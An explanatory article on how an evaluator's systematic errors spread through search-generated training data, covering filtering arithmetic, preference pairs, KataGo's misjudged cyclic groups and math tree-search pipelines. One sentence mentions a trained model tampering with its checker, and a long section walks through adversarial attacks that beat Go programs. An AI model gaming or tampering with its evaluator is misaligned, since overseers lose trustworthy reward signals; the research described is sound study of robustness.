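# How an evaluator's blind spots spread through search-generated training data

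## How search-generated training data is made and where the evaluator's errors enter it

Search-generated training data is material that an AI system produces in bulk and an automatic check filters, keeping only the better samples for training a model. The material can be solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, chat answers, moves in a board game, or long records of a software agent at work. Developers turned to it because good human examples of difficult work are scarce and expensive, while a model can attempt the same problem dozens of times at little cost. Go programs learned this way from their own games before language models did. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was training its reasoning model R1 partly on about 600,000 reasoning samples that had passed such a filter, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The practice has since become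 routine in training agents.

Search pipelines often discard more outputs than they keep, so the evaluator that selects the outputs shapes the next model as much as the model that generates them. Occasional evaluator errors do limited harm, but an evaluator that consistently misjudges the same kind of output passes that error on to the next model.

### Propose, evaluate, keep, retrain

The loop has four steps: proposing candidates, evaluating them, keeping those that pass, and retraining on them. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it on small video games. The model in training (the policy) reads a one-paragraph brief for a game and writes eight complete projects. A game engine then tries to start each project and records any error. The engine is the evaluator, the general name for whatever scores or filters the candidates. The researchers keep the projects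 that start cleanly and contain at least three files. They add these to the 111 reference projects they began with and train the model again on the enlarged set. The new model becomes the policy, and the loop starts over.

In the first round, the policy wrote 888 projects, of which 67 entered the training set. The next policy learned from only those 67 projects in that round, which is why Zhou and colleagues write that "the acceptance filter defines the next training distribution".

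Few evaluators are as simple as a game engine. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evaluators that developers use for language models by where the verdict comes from. Reward models have learned to score answers from examples of what people or other models preferred. Fixed rules include answer keys and suites of software tests. Judges are language models that give a verdict on request. Most of these evaluators assess a finished answer, but a process reward model scores every step of a solution.

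Developers also combine several filters. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a program discards runs that don't end in a valid plan, and a judge then removes those with incoherent explanations, leaving about 2,000 for training. *RSI-Prime* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that train other models. It keeps a run only if the run passes four judges and the resulting model closes more than half the score gap between the untrained base model and the ready-made instruction-following version.

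In a common variant, one model's attempts are used to train another. *Marathoner* (2026) had the large model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments, then trained a much smaller model on the 40,820 successful runs. The smaller model does not generate the next round of data, but the evaluator's errors still enter the data it learns from.

### Pruning, rejection sampling and preference pairs

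Pipelines differ in when the evaluator acts, and in tree search it scores unfinished work. A language model solving a mathematics problem writes one step at a time and could write something different at each step. A search tree holds these alternatives, and each branch is a partial solution. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey systems that score partial solutions, extend the promising ones and turn the best finished paths into training data. Pruning drops a partial solution and everything that could have followed from it. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used method, seldom needs to delete a branch. It runs trial continuations, passes their scores back up the tree and spends its later effort where the scores are high, so a branch with low scores gets few visits. If the evaluator gives a good beginning a low score, nobody finds out how that solution would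 have ended.

In rejection sampling, the policy writes many complete answers, the evaluator accepts some of them, and training uses only those. This is wasteful for long agent runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to improve a pipeline that discards about 61% of its runs, yet a manual check of 20 runs found that even in the failed ones, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. Some newer methods therefore use the evaluator during the run. In *JudgeMix* (2026), a judge accepts the policy's action at each step or replaces it with an expert model's action.

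The remaining form of data is preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt, with one marked better. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe. The policy answers a question 8 or 16 times, a high-scoring answer becomes the winner and a low-scoring one the loser, and training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. If the evaluator wrongly gives a good answer a low score, that answer can become the loser, and training then pushes the policy away from it, whereas rejection sampling would only leave it out of the training data.

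### How many wrong answers survive

A false positive is a bad candidate that the evaluator accepts, and a false negative is a good candidate that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluator errors in reinforcement learning, a related method in which the evaluator's verdict is used directly as the reward. It locates the errors at four points: the answer key may be wrong or incomplete; the software that extracts the final answer may misread it; the checker, test suite or judge may be faulty; and in some setups the model being trained can tamper with the checker. Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker had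 a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model doing the same job had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%.

What such a rate means for the training data depends on what the policy sends in. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers and 200 are correct. The evaluator accepts all 200, and it also accepts 30% of the 800 wrong ones, which makes 240. The training set now holds 440 answers, and 240 of them, about 55%, are wrong. In general, if a share *a* of the candidates is correct, every correct candidate passes, and a share *e* of the wrong ones passes, then

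wrong share among survivors = (1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

The numerator counts the wrong answers that pass, and the denominator counts all the answers that pass. When *a* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.3, the evaluator rejects 70% of the wrong answers. More than half of the answers that pass are still wrong, compared with 80% before filtering.

The same evaluator looks excellent on easy problems. If the policy is right 80% of the time, only 7% of the samples the evaluator accepts are wrong, but if the policy is right 5% of the time, 85% are wrong. The worst data therefore comes from the hardest problems, where developers most want new examples.

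Rao and colleagues derive the same expression, also assuming that every correct answer passes, and they checked its main implication by hand. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each problem up to eight times, and a program compared its final answers with a key. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then re-examined 100 accepted answers from each of three groups of problems. They found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong on problems where the first two attempts gave one accepted and one rejected answer. The share rose to 35% where the first accepted answer came on the third or fourth attempt, and to 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. The trend fits the formula but does not prove that *e* stays constant as problems get harder, since a rise in *e* would produce the same pattern.

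Many of these false positives were probably lucky guesses. The examples that Rao and colleagues print reach the right number through flawed reasoning, which a program that checks only the final answer cannot detect. Language models did not catch most of the false positives either. Two judges that re-examined larger samples from the hardest group marked 12.6% and 24.4% as wrong, so a developer who audits with a judge instead of a mathematician may find half of the errors or fewer.

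If only a share *t* of the correct answers passes, rather than all of them, *ta* replaces *a* in the denominator and the wrong share goes up. The language-model verifier on MATH-500 had *e* = 0.336 and *t* = 0.838. If those rates held for a policy that is right one time in five, about 62% of the answers that passed would be wrong.

### Blind spots and random error

The formula counts errors but ignores which candidates they fall on, which matters a great deal for the next model. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on anything else about the answer. For their experiments, they built checkers with systematic errors, including one that accepts any answer containing a certain word and one that rejects correct answers written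 in English. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the evaluator consistently misjudges a kind of candidate.

An evaluator that makes random errors accepts some bad answers and rejects some good ones. The good answers it rejects are a fair sample of all the good answers, so the mix of methods and styles stays roughly the same, and drawing more candidates makes up for the loss. If the evaluator has a blind spot, drawing more candidates makes the dataset larger but leaves the same gap in it.

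*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the long-run behavior of a very simple learner, one that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation. After a first batch of real data, the learner retrains only on data points it generated itself. The evaluator has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a point only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. In the early rounds, filtering helps because it removes noise. Over many rounds, with enough accepted data in each, the learner converges on the evaluator's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. In a 60-round simulation with a biased evaluator, the learner ended at the evaluator's values, and it reached them faster when the evaluator was stricter. A linear equation is much simpler than a language model, and few developers would stop using real data altogether,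 but the result shows that making an evaluator stricter does not correct its bias.

Relying on agreement among the policy's own answers can also let errors through. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a pipeline for a model that reasons about images and physical tasks. The pipeline favours questions on which the policy's repeated answers agree, and treats the agreement as a sign of sound reasoning. This filters out lucky guesses but not mistakes that the policy makes every time.

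### Two equally good styles and five chances to prune

Pruning can turn a modest bias into a large one because the evaluator acts at every step. Suppose a policy solves problems in two equally good styles and uses each half the time. Only one style is familiar to the evaluator, perhaps because its training data was full of it. Every solution takes five steps, and at each step the evaluator keeps a partial solution with probability 0.95 if it is in the familiar style and 0.80 if it is in the unfamiliar one.

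A familiar solution survives all five steps with probability 0.95 to the fifth power, about 77%. An unfamiliar one survives with probability 0.80 to the fifth power, about 33%. The unfamiliar style makes up 33 of every 110 survivors, or about 30%. If the next policy copies the survivors exactly, it begins the second round with that split. The same filter then cuts the unfamiliar style's share to about 15% in the second round and 7% in the third.

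Every accepted solution in this example is correct, so precision is 100% and anyone who inspects the training set will find nothing wrong with it. If the evaluator had instead kept each good step with probability 0.875 regardless of style, it would have lost about half of all solutions but left the split between styles at 50/50.

The example makes several assumptions. The styles are equally good; if the unfamiliar one were worse, the evaluator would be doing its job. The odds are the same at every step, independent of one another, and fixed from round to round. The policy copies exactly, whereas real training generalises from its data and may soften the shift or sharpen it. And no outside examples come in. That last assumption is easy to relax. Suppose half of each round's training set consists of survivors and the other half of a fixed reference set in which both styles are equally common:

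| Round | Unfamiliar style, survivors only | Unfamiliar style, half reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 15% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 35% |

With reference data the unfamiliar style levels off near 34%. It loses ground but does not vanish.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule behind the middle column. The next distribution equals the current one multiplied by a selection factor, which is high for candidates the filter tends to pick and low for the others. In the first round of the example, the factor is about 1.4 for the familiar style and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained only on selected data ends up producing only what the selection rates highest, and that a steady share of real data limits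 the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that shift as the model changes. Again, the result depends on the data: with selected data alone, an outcome with enough of a head start locks in, while reference data leads to a single stable balance.

### Bad material admitted, good material never seen

The evaluator can pass its errors to the next model by admitting bad material, which the model then learns to imitate, or by discarding good material, which the model is then never trained on.

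A developer can find bad solutions in the training data by reading a sample of, say, a hundred accepted answers, as the mathematicians did for Rao and colleagues. Good solutions that the evaluator wrongly excluded are harder to detect, because the developer would have to go back through the rejected answers or, where the search used pruning, finish solutions that it abandoned halfway.

Zhou and colleagues found that false negatives did almost no harm in code, but they removed correct answers evenly across problems, whereas an evaluator's blind spots remove more from some kinds of problem than from others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Yi and colleagues saw something similar with images. They retrained a generator of handwritten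 digits 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The digits improved quickly and then stopped improving, which they attributed partly to the verifier disproportionately rejecting the kinds of image that were hard for the generator to produce.

The usual progress checks may not reveal either problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that the same verifier often selects the training data, ranks the finished policies and supplies the reward, and that one error looks like a correct result in all three uses. A developer who scores the new policy with the evaluator that filtered its training data can expect a higher score, even if the policy has learned to make errors that the evaluator accepts or has stopped producing good work that the evaluator rejects.

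## Go programs whose self-play rarely reaches the positions they misjudge

The rules of Go determine who won, so a program that trains on its own games learns from real results. The strongest Go programs still misjudge certain positions that a novice could learn to handle, and years of further training have not fixed this. Those positions almost never occur in the programs' own games, so the programs have very few examples from which to learn to judge them correctly.

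In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever occupies and surrounds more points at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

### How AlphaZero-style training works

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying human games, and its successor AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Other programmers soon built their own versions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which became one of the strongest free Go programs.

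These programs use a neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the policy output assigns a probability to every legal move, and the value output, which is the evaluator, estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy to propose moves and follows each trial continuation until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It then passes the network's value for that position back up the tree as the score. Each trial is called a visit.

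At every position on the way down, the search picks the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

*Q* is the average value the search has found so far for the move. *P* is the move's prior, the probability that the policy output gave it before any search. The total counts visits to all the moves in that position, and the constant *c* sets the weight of exploration (KataGo used 1.1). A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits accumulate, so the search relies increasingly on *Q*.

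Each finished game then supplies two training targets, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains. The policy output learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game. The updated network plays the next batch of games. This works because search often corrects the network's first guess. It may find a strong reply to a move the network favored, or find that a move the network rated as unlikely turns out well. When the search mostly repeats the first guess, the policy learns little, even from many positions.

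### A good move that waits for 2,700 visits

The selection rule can starve a move that the network underrates. Take *c* = 1.5 and a position with two moves worth considering. The favourite has a prior of 0.95 and a value of 0.55, meaning a 55% chance of winning. The other move has a prior of 0.001. The search has not tried it yet and has to assume a value, say 0.50. (KataGo usually assumes somewhat less than the value of the current position.) While the favourite receives every visit, the scores develop like this:

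| Visits so far | Score of the favourite | Score of the untried move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.515 |
| 1,000 | 0.595 | 0.547 |
| 2,700 | 0.577 | 0.578 |

The search first tries the unvisited move after about 2,700 visits. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 playouts per move, and KataGo's full searches in 2019 used between 600 and 1,000, so a self-play search would have stopped long before trying it.

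A higher assumed value doesn't solve this. If the search assumed 0.55 for both moves, the unlikely one would still get its first visit only after about 950 visits. One visit isn't enough either. If the network wrongly evaluates the resulting position at 0.50, the second visit comes only after about 7,800. The policy output trains on the visit counts, in which this move has a zero, so its prior can fall further in the next network. The move stays in the tree, but with a limited search the effect is much the same as when a learned verifier prunes a step in a mathematical proof.

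AlphaZero partly addresses this problem by adding random noise to the priors at the root, the position where the program has to move. KataGo does the same, combining 75% of the network's prior with 25% noise. A few moves receive a lot of the noise, and most receive almost none. If the neglected move received a tenth of the noise, its prior would rise from 0.001 to about 0.026, and its first visit would come after about 35 visits instead of 2,700.

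Wu noticed in informal tests that the search could still miss a good move boosted by noise, because the network's early evaluation of the move might be poor enough to stop the search from following it up. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on any root move that has received at least one. The minimum is √(2 · *P* · total visits), which comes to five or six for the boosted move in a 600-visit search. Because most noise moves are bad, KataGo then subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the search found the move to be good.

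All of this happens at the root, so if a game depends on a reply the opponent could make ten moves later, the search has to find that reply with the network's ordinary priors and values. One odd move at the root also seldom leads to an unusual formation that takes both players dozens of moves to build.

### Real results, but for too few positions

In AlphaZero-style training, the evaluator's value output influences which moves the program plays, but the rules of Go determine the label. The evaluator therefore cannot cause a wrong answer to be labelled right, as a filter for language-model outputs can. If self-play regularly reached a misjudged position and the supposed winner kept losing, training would move the value closer to the correct one.

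However, a game's result is only as informative as the play that led to it. Each game gives a single win or loss, which Wu describes as a noisy signal, and the wrong side may win if both sides overlook the same capture. Correcting an error therefore takes many games in which one side finds the refutation.

Self-play may not expose a Go program's blind spots, even though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that an idealised form of it converges in theory on a strategy no opponent can exploit. A real program plays both its training games and its test games against an opponent with the same habits. In KataGo's 2019 training run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one to replace it. If the two networks share a blind spot, nothing in particular steers their games towards it, so the new network can pass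 without ever facing the positions it misjudges.

### The cyclic-group attack

Wang and colleagues searched for such positions by training an adversary, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and consulted KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game at a bad moment for KataGo. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. This produced an adversary that used a different trick, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

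This adversary places a group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a closed ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate drops sharply late in the game, often one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer prevent it.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped surprisingly little. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A bigger search relies on the same value output at the ends of its branches, so it detects the danger only if it gets close enough to the capture for the network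 to recognise it.

The adversary is otherwise a weak Go player and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned its strategy from its game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

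Other programs had the same weakness. The adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, even though it had never trained against either program and was predicting their replies as if they were KataGo. Human players later used the cyclic trick to beat both programs and the commercial program FineArt.

### The developer's explanation

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu offered an explanation based on both the network's design and the scarcity of examples. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network can pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This gives the right answer for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total keeps going round and includes the same liberties two or three times,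 so the network evaluates a ring that is about to die as comfortably safe.

Wu supported this explanation by editing the problem positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgment went away. He was over 70% confident in the general account. Wang and colleagues found a compatible result inside the network. A few channels in one layer reacted very differently to a position with a ring than to the same position with one stone changed to break the ring.

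Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason appear in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case appears only every few years. A shortcut that miscounts rings is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with a method that is harder to learn and takes up more of the network. KataGo's 2019 run had 4.2 million games, so at Wu's rate no more than about 4,200 contained such a ring, and probably not all of those were decided by it.

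### Starting games inside the gap

If a program misjudges positions because its self-play rarely reaches them, a developer can start some games from those positions. Wu tried this years before the cyclic attack, on a Go problem from 1713 that many players consider the hardest ever composed. The strongest programs of 2019 analyzed it poorly. Wu trained KataGo for a week, starting about 70% of its games from the problem or its variations, and reported the outcome on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Without being given the best moves, KataGo learned to analyze the position well, rediscovered most of the surprising moves that humans had found, and suggested three new ones.

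Devoting most of a training run to one problem is not a general remedy, and the next repair used a smaller share of training. It targeted the flying dagger, a corner opening so intricate that Go programs regularly misplayed it. KataGo's release notes, *Experimental Neural Nets*, describe networks whose self-play took 5% to 10% of its starting positions from human games and other outside sources. Some of these were "hint" positions, in which the search had to give extra attention to a particular unexpected move. A hint directly addresses the starvation in the worked example, because the move no longer needs a high prior or lucky noise to be searched. The program still had to play out the game, and it still learned from the result whether the move was good.

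According to the notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker in matches against the earlier ones, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that rarely arise in self-play. A developer who judged progress only by such matches might have discarded the fix.

Tom Tseng and other researchers, several of whom had worked on the original attack, later trained a new Go program without KataGo's hand-made positions. Their web page *Vision transformer* describes two games it played against the professional Ryan Li. The program fell behind in the flying dagger opening and lost the first game, then won the second, in which Li had agreed to avoid that opening. Two games are weak evidence, but the old weakness apparently returned when training did nothing to prevent it.

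### Repairs to the cyclic weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's public training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported that the network's predictions for many of these positions shifted dramatically within two months, with no sign yet of levelling off. This is good evidence that the network had misjudged such positions because self-play rarely reached them, since ordinary self-play results were enough to correct it once games started near them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits.

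Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on newer KataGo networks and tried two other repairs. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training set. Another adversary, which favoured bigger rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

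The "gift" attack exploits another weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that should have died survives. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing power as that network. Unlike the cyclic attacks, it became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Seeding games with rings could hardly have prevented this attack, since developers can only seed positions for weaknesses that somebody has noticed.

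In the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. Live games against the adversary made up 18% of the training games, a far larger share than in KataGo's own run. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time, but the next adversary then found another variation on the ring. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the final network, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the network's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore at least made it harder for attacks trained with little computing power to succeed against deep search.

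Humans see these variations as the same trick, so someone who has learned to watch for an endangered ring can deal with a large or small one, whatever the stones inside look like. The networks seem to learn the cases more or less separately, and finding each new case takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

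| Network under attack | KataGo-side visits per move | Games won by the best cyclic adversary reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no repair | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, seeded positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more seeded positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

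The 27% comes from the project's page *Positional adversarial training*. The table does not rank the repairs, because the adversaries differ in how long they trained and where they started. For instance, the rise from 27% to 56% may reflect a better adversary rather than a worse KataGo. But every repaired network lost often to some program that plays Go badly.

### Is the network design to blame?

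Wu partly blames the convolutional design, and the third repair tested that explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced the design with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. They trained it only on games against itself. With enough search it played at about the level of top professionals, yet a retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

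Liberty counts circulating between neighbouring points therefore can't fully explain the misjudgments. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself has little reason to explore unfamiliar strategies. They reach this conclusion by elimination, after testing one transformer, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

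In the 2025 paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The mixed network reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, so the design does seem to matter, at least against known attacks. However, nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, a test that the earlier repairs failed.

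Both of these networks had learned full-size Go from a million human games, without self-play, but the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. This weakens the argument that self-play itself is to blame and fits Wu's point about scarcity. Large endangered rings are rare in human games too, so a program trained on either source sees too few of them.

KataGo moved to transformers in August 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks play significantly stronger and make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These are gains in ordinary strength, which had not kept earlier networks from misjudging cyclic groups, and AI Sensei gives no figures for those groups.

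KataGo's much-publicised defeat the month before has little bearing on the matter. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and began the deciding game about 18 points behind. Shin won that game by avoiding fights. He chose the flying dagger in the second game, but according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), he did so to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

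### Searching for misjudged positions

Seeding and hints depend on someone knowing which positions the network misjudges. Two recent methods are meant to let the program find those positions itself.

In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) restart games from positions where the program's evaluations and the final result disagreed most. They call this disagreement "regret" and measure it as the squared difference between the search's value and the result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. They train a second pair of network outputs to identify high-regret positions in the search tree that no game has played out. The program keeps a small store of the highest-regret positions and begins half its games from them. As it masters a position, the regret falls and other positions replace it in the store.

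On small boards in Go, Othello and Hex, regret-guided training produced programs that were on average 77 rating points stronger than plain AlphaZero, enough to win about 61% of games against it. In a longer test on a strong 9-by-9 Go network, another 40 rounds of ordinary training raised its win rate against KataGo only from 69.3% to 70.2%, which is within the margin of error. The same amount of regret-guided training raised it to 78.2%, so ordinary self-play had evidently left correctable errors.

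The method can only choose among positions that a game or a search has reached, and it learns what counts as regret from finished games. If neither copy of the program ever captures a ring, the evaluation never differs from the result, and the method does not prioritize the position. The experiments measured playing strength and did not test whether the method makes attacks harder.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search so that the program plays towards positions it tends to misjudge. The search applies the usual selection rule on the program's own turns in the tree, but on the opponent's turns it applies that rule only for the first few visits, five in the main experiment. For all later visits, it samples the opponent's moves in the same proportions as in those first visits, even if some of the moves turn out to be blunders. The search therefore examines the program's own options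 deeply but models an opponent who barely looks ahead, which favours moves that set problems a shallow search gets wrong.

One of Joshi's chess examples shows how this changes the data. On a scale from −1 (Black wins) to 1 (White wins), the network rated a position at 0.004, practically equal, when White was losing at −0.82. Ordinary search detected the danger and chose a different move for White, so the position never appeared in its self-play and the network's error went uncorrected. Search-contempt mistakenly chose the move that led to it, which put the position and its consequences into a game from which the next network could learn.

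AlphaZero varies its training games mainly by sometimes playing moves that its search ranked lower, which weakens its play. Joshi compared this method with search-contempt at settings that produced a similar balance of wins, draws and losses in self-play. In a 100-game match, search-contempt won 37, drew 46 and lost 17, an advantage of about 70 rating points. After skimming the games, Joshi roughly estimated that interesting positions came up 20 to 30 times as often with search-contempt.

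He did not train a network on these games, and he presents better resistance to attacks only as a possibility. Cyclic groups would be a hard test for the method, which finds positions that five visits misjudge and a thousand visits get right. KataGo can misjudge a cyclic group even at a million visits, until the capture is nearly complete. When the shallow and deep searches make the same mistake, the method has no difference between them to use.

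## Tree search in mathematical reasoning and the valid solutions it prunes

An answer key can label a language model's finished solutions to math problems as correct or incorrect, much as the rules of Go determine who won a finished game. During a tree search, however, a learned evaluator scores the unfinished solutions, and those scores determine which ones the policy completes.

Two 2024 pipelines helped establish the practice of turning such trees into training data. One checks finished solutions against an answer key, and the other relies entirely on the model's own evaluations.

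### ReST-MCTS and the tree that labels its own steps

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained two models side by side. The policy writes solution steps, and a process reward model gives each partial solution a value from 0 to 1. The value should reflect both correctness and progress, so the training target for it changes with each step:

new value = old value ± (1 − old value) / (*m* + 1)

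The sign is plus for a correct step and minus for a wrong one, and the value never drops below 0. *m* is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. Three correct steps that complete a solution have values of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the third step instead contains an arithmetic error that one more step could fix, *m* is 1 and the value falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

The method uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, selecting branches much as Go programs do but without the prior. At the end of a branch, the policy writes three possible next steps. The process reward model scores them, and the search looks up to two steps beyond the best one before updating the values higher in the tree. By default it repeats this up to 50 times.

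Afterwards, the pipeline drops every branch that never reached an answer, checks the remaining answers against the key and trains the policy on the correct solutions. The tree also supplies new labels for the process reward model. A step counts as correct if at least one branch below it reached the right answer. The next round of search uses both updated models.

Under this rule, the process reward model influences its own future labels. Suppose a step is sound and the policy completes it correctly 30% of the time. If the step has a high value and the search finishes ten solutions from it, the chance that all ten fail is below 3%. If the step has a low value and the search finishes only one, the tree has a 70% chance of labeling the step as wrong, provided a nearby branch succeeded. If the search finishes none, the step drops out of the data. The bonus for rarely visited branches works against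 this loop, but the published results compare whole pipelines and don't show how strong it is.

To train the first process reward model on science questions, the researchers took 11,554 correct solutions and had a weak language model write alternative next steps. They treated all the alternatives as wrong without checking them, so any that happened to be right taught the reward model to reject valid steps. On held-out examples, the reward model came within 0.1 of the target value 69.3% of the time.

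After two rounds, Llama-3-8B's score on the MATH competition problems rose from 20.8% to 34.3%. Rejection sampling with an answer key reached 33.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on tree search. The other two models ended lower on MATH than they began, although their averages over three benchmarks improved. One of them, a version of Mistral-7B, rose from 29.3% to 31.1% and then fell to 24.4%. Rejection sampling lowered its score about as much, so the drop is not clearly due to tree search.

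### Rejected thoughts as bad examples

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses no answer key. The policy generates ten candidates for the next step, called thoughts, and evaluates each one itself, with a short justification and a verdict of "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point). The pipeline averages several verdicts for each thought, keeps the five best thoughts and continues from those until it has a complete solution.

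Each step on the selected path then becomes the winner of several preference pairs. The losers are the other thoughts that continued from the same point. Some losers had survived pruning at their own step but were not on the selected path, and a loser can even have a higher score than the winner. About 200 questions produced 6,531 pairs.

Without an answer key, the selected path can contain errors. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. The path found by tree search gives the date of Edgar Allan Poe's enlistment as August 16, 1827, and ends with the answer "1827". The year is right, but Poe enlisted in May. A pair built from that path would have taught the policy to prefer the wrong date.

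The method still raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points across three models and seven datasets. The trained models roughly matched the tree search that had produced their data, although the search took about 57 times as long per question. Only one of the datasets, a set of simple word problems, involves arithmetic. The others consist of factual questions and claims.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also tested whether the choice of losers matters. On one dataset, using only the lowest-scoring thoughts as losers worked about as well as using all the unselected ones. If training against decent alternatives did serious harm, using only the lowest-scoring thoughts should have worked better. But the test measured the accuracy of a single answer, which can stay the same while the range of solutions narrows.

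Another of their experiments suggests such narrowing. When they trained a model on only the selected paths and then ran tree search with it, accuracy was about three points lower than with the untrained model. They suspect that the trained model produced less varied thoughts, leaving the search less to choose from. The test set had at most 300 questions, so the drop amounts to fewer than ten answers.

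### Newer pipelines that branch without discarding

More recent methods often use the tree to decide where to sample more, and keep their earlier samples. In *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the policy first samples complete solutions as usual. A learned evaluator then estimates where a new attempt would improve most on the existing solution, and the policy samples new endings from that point. The original solutions stay in the training batch.

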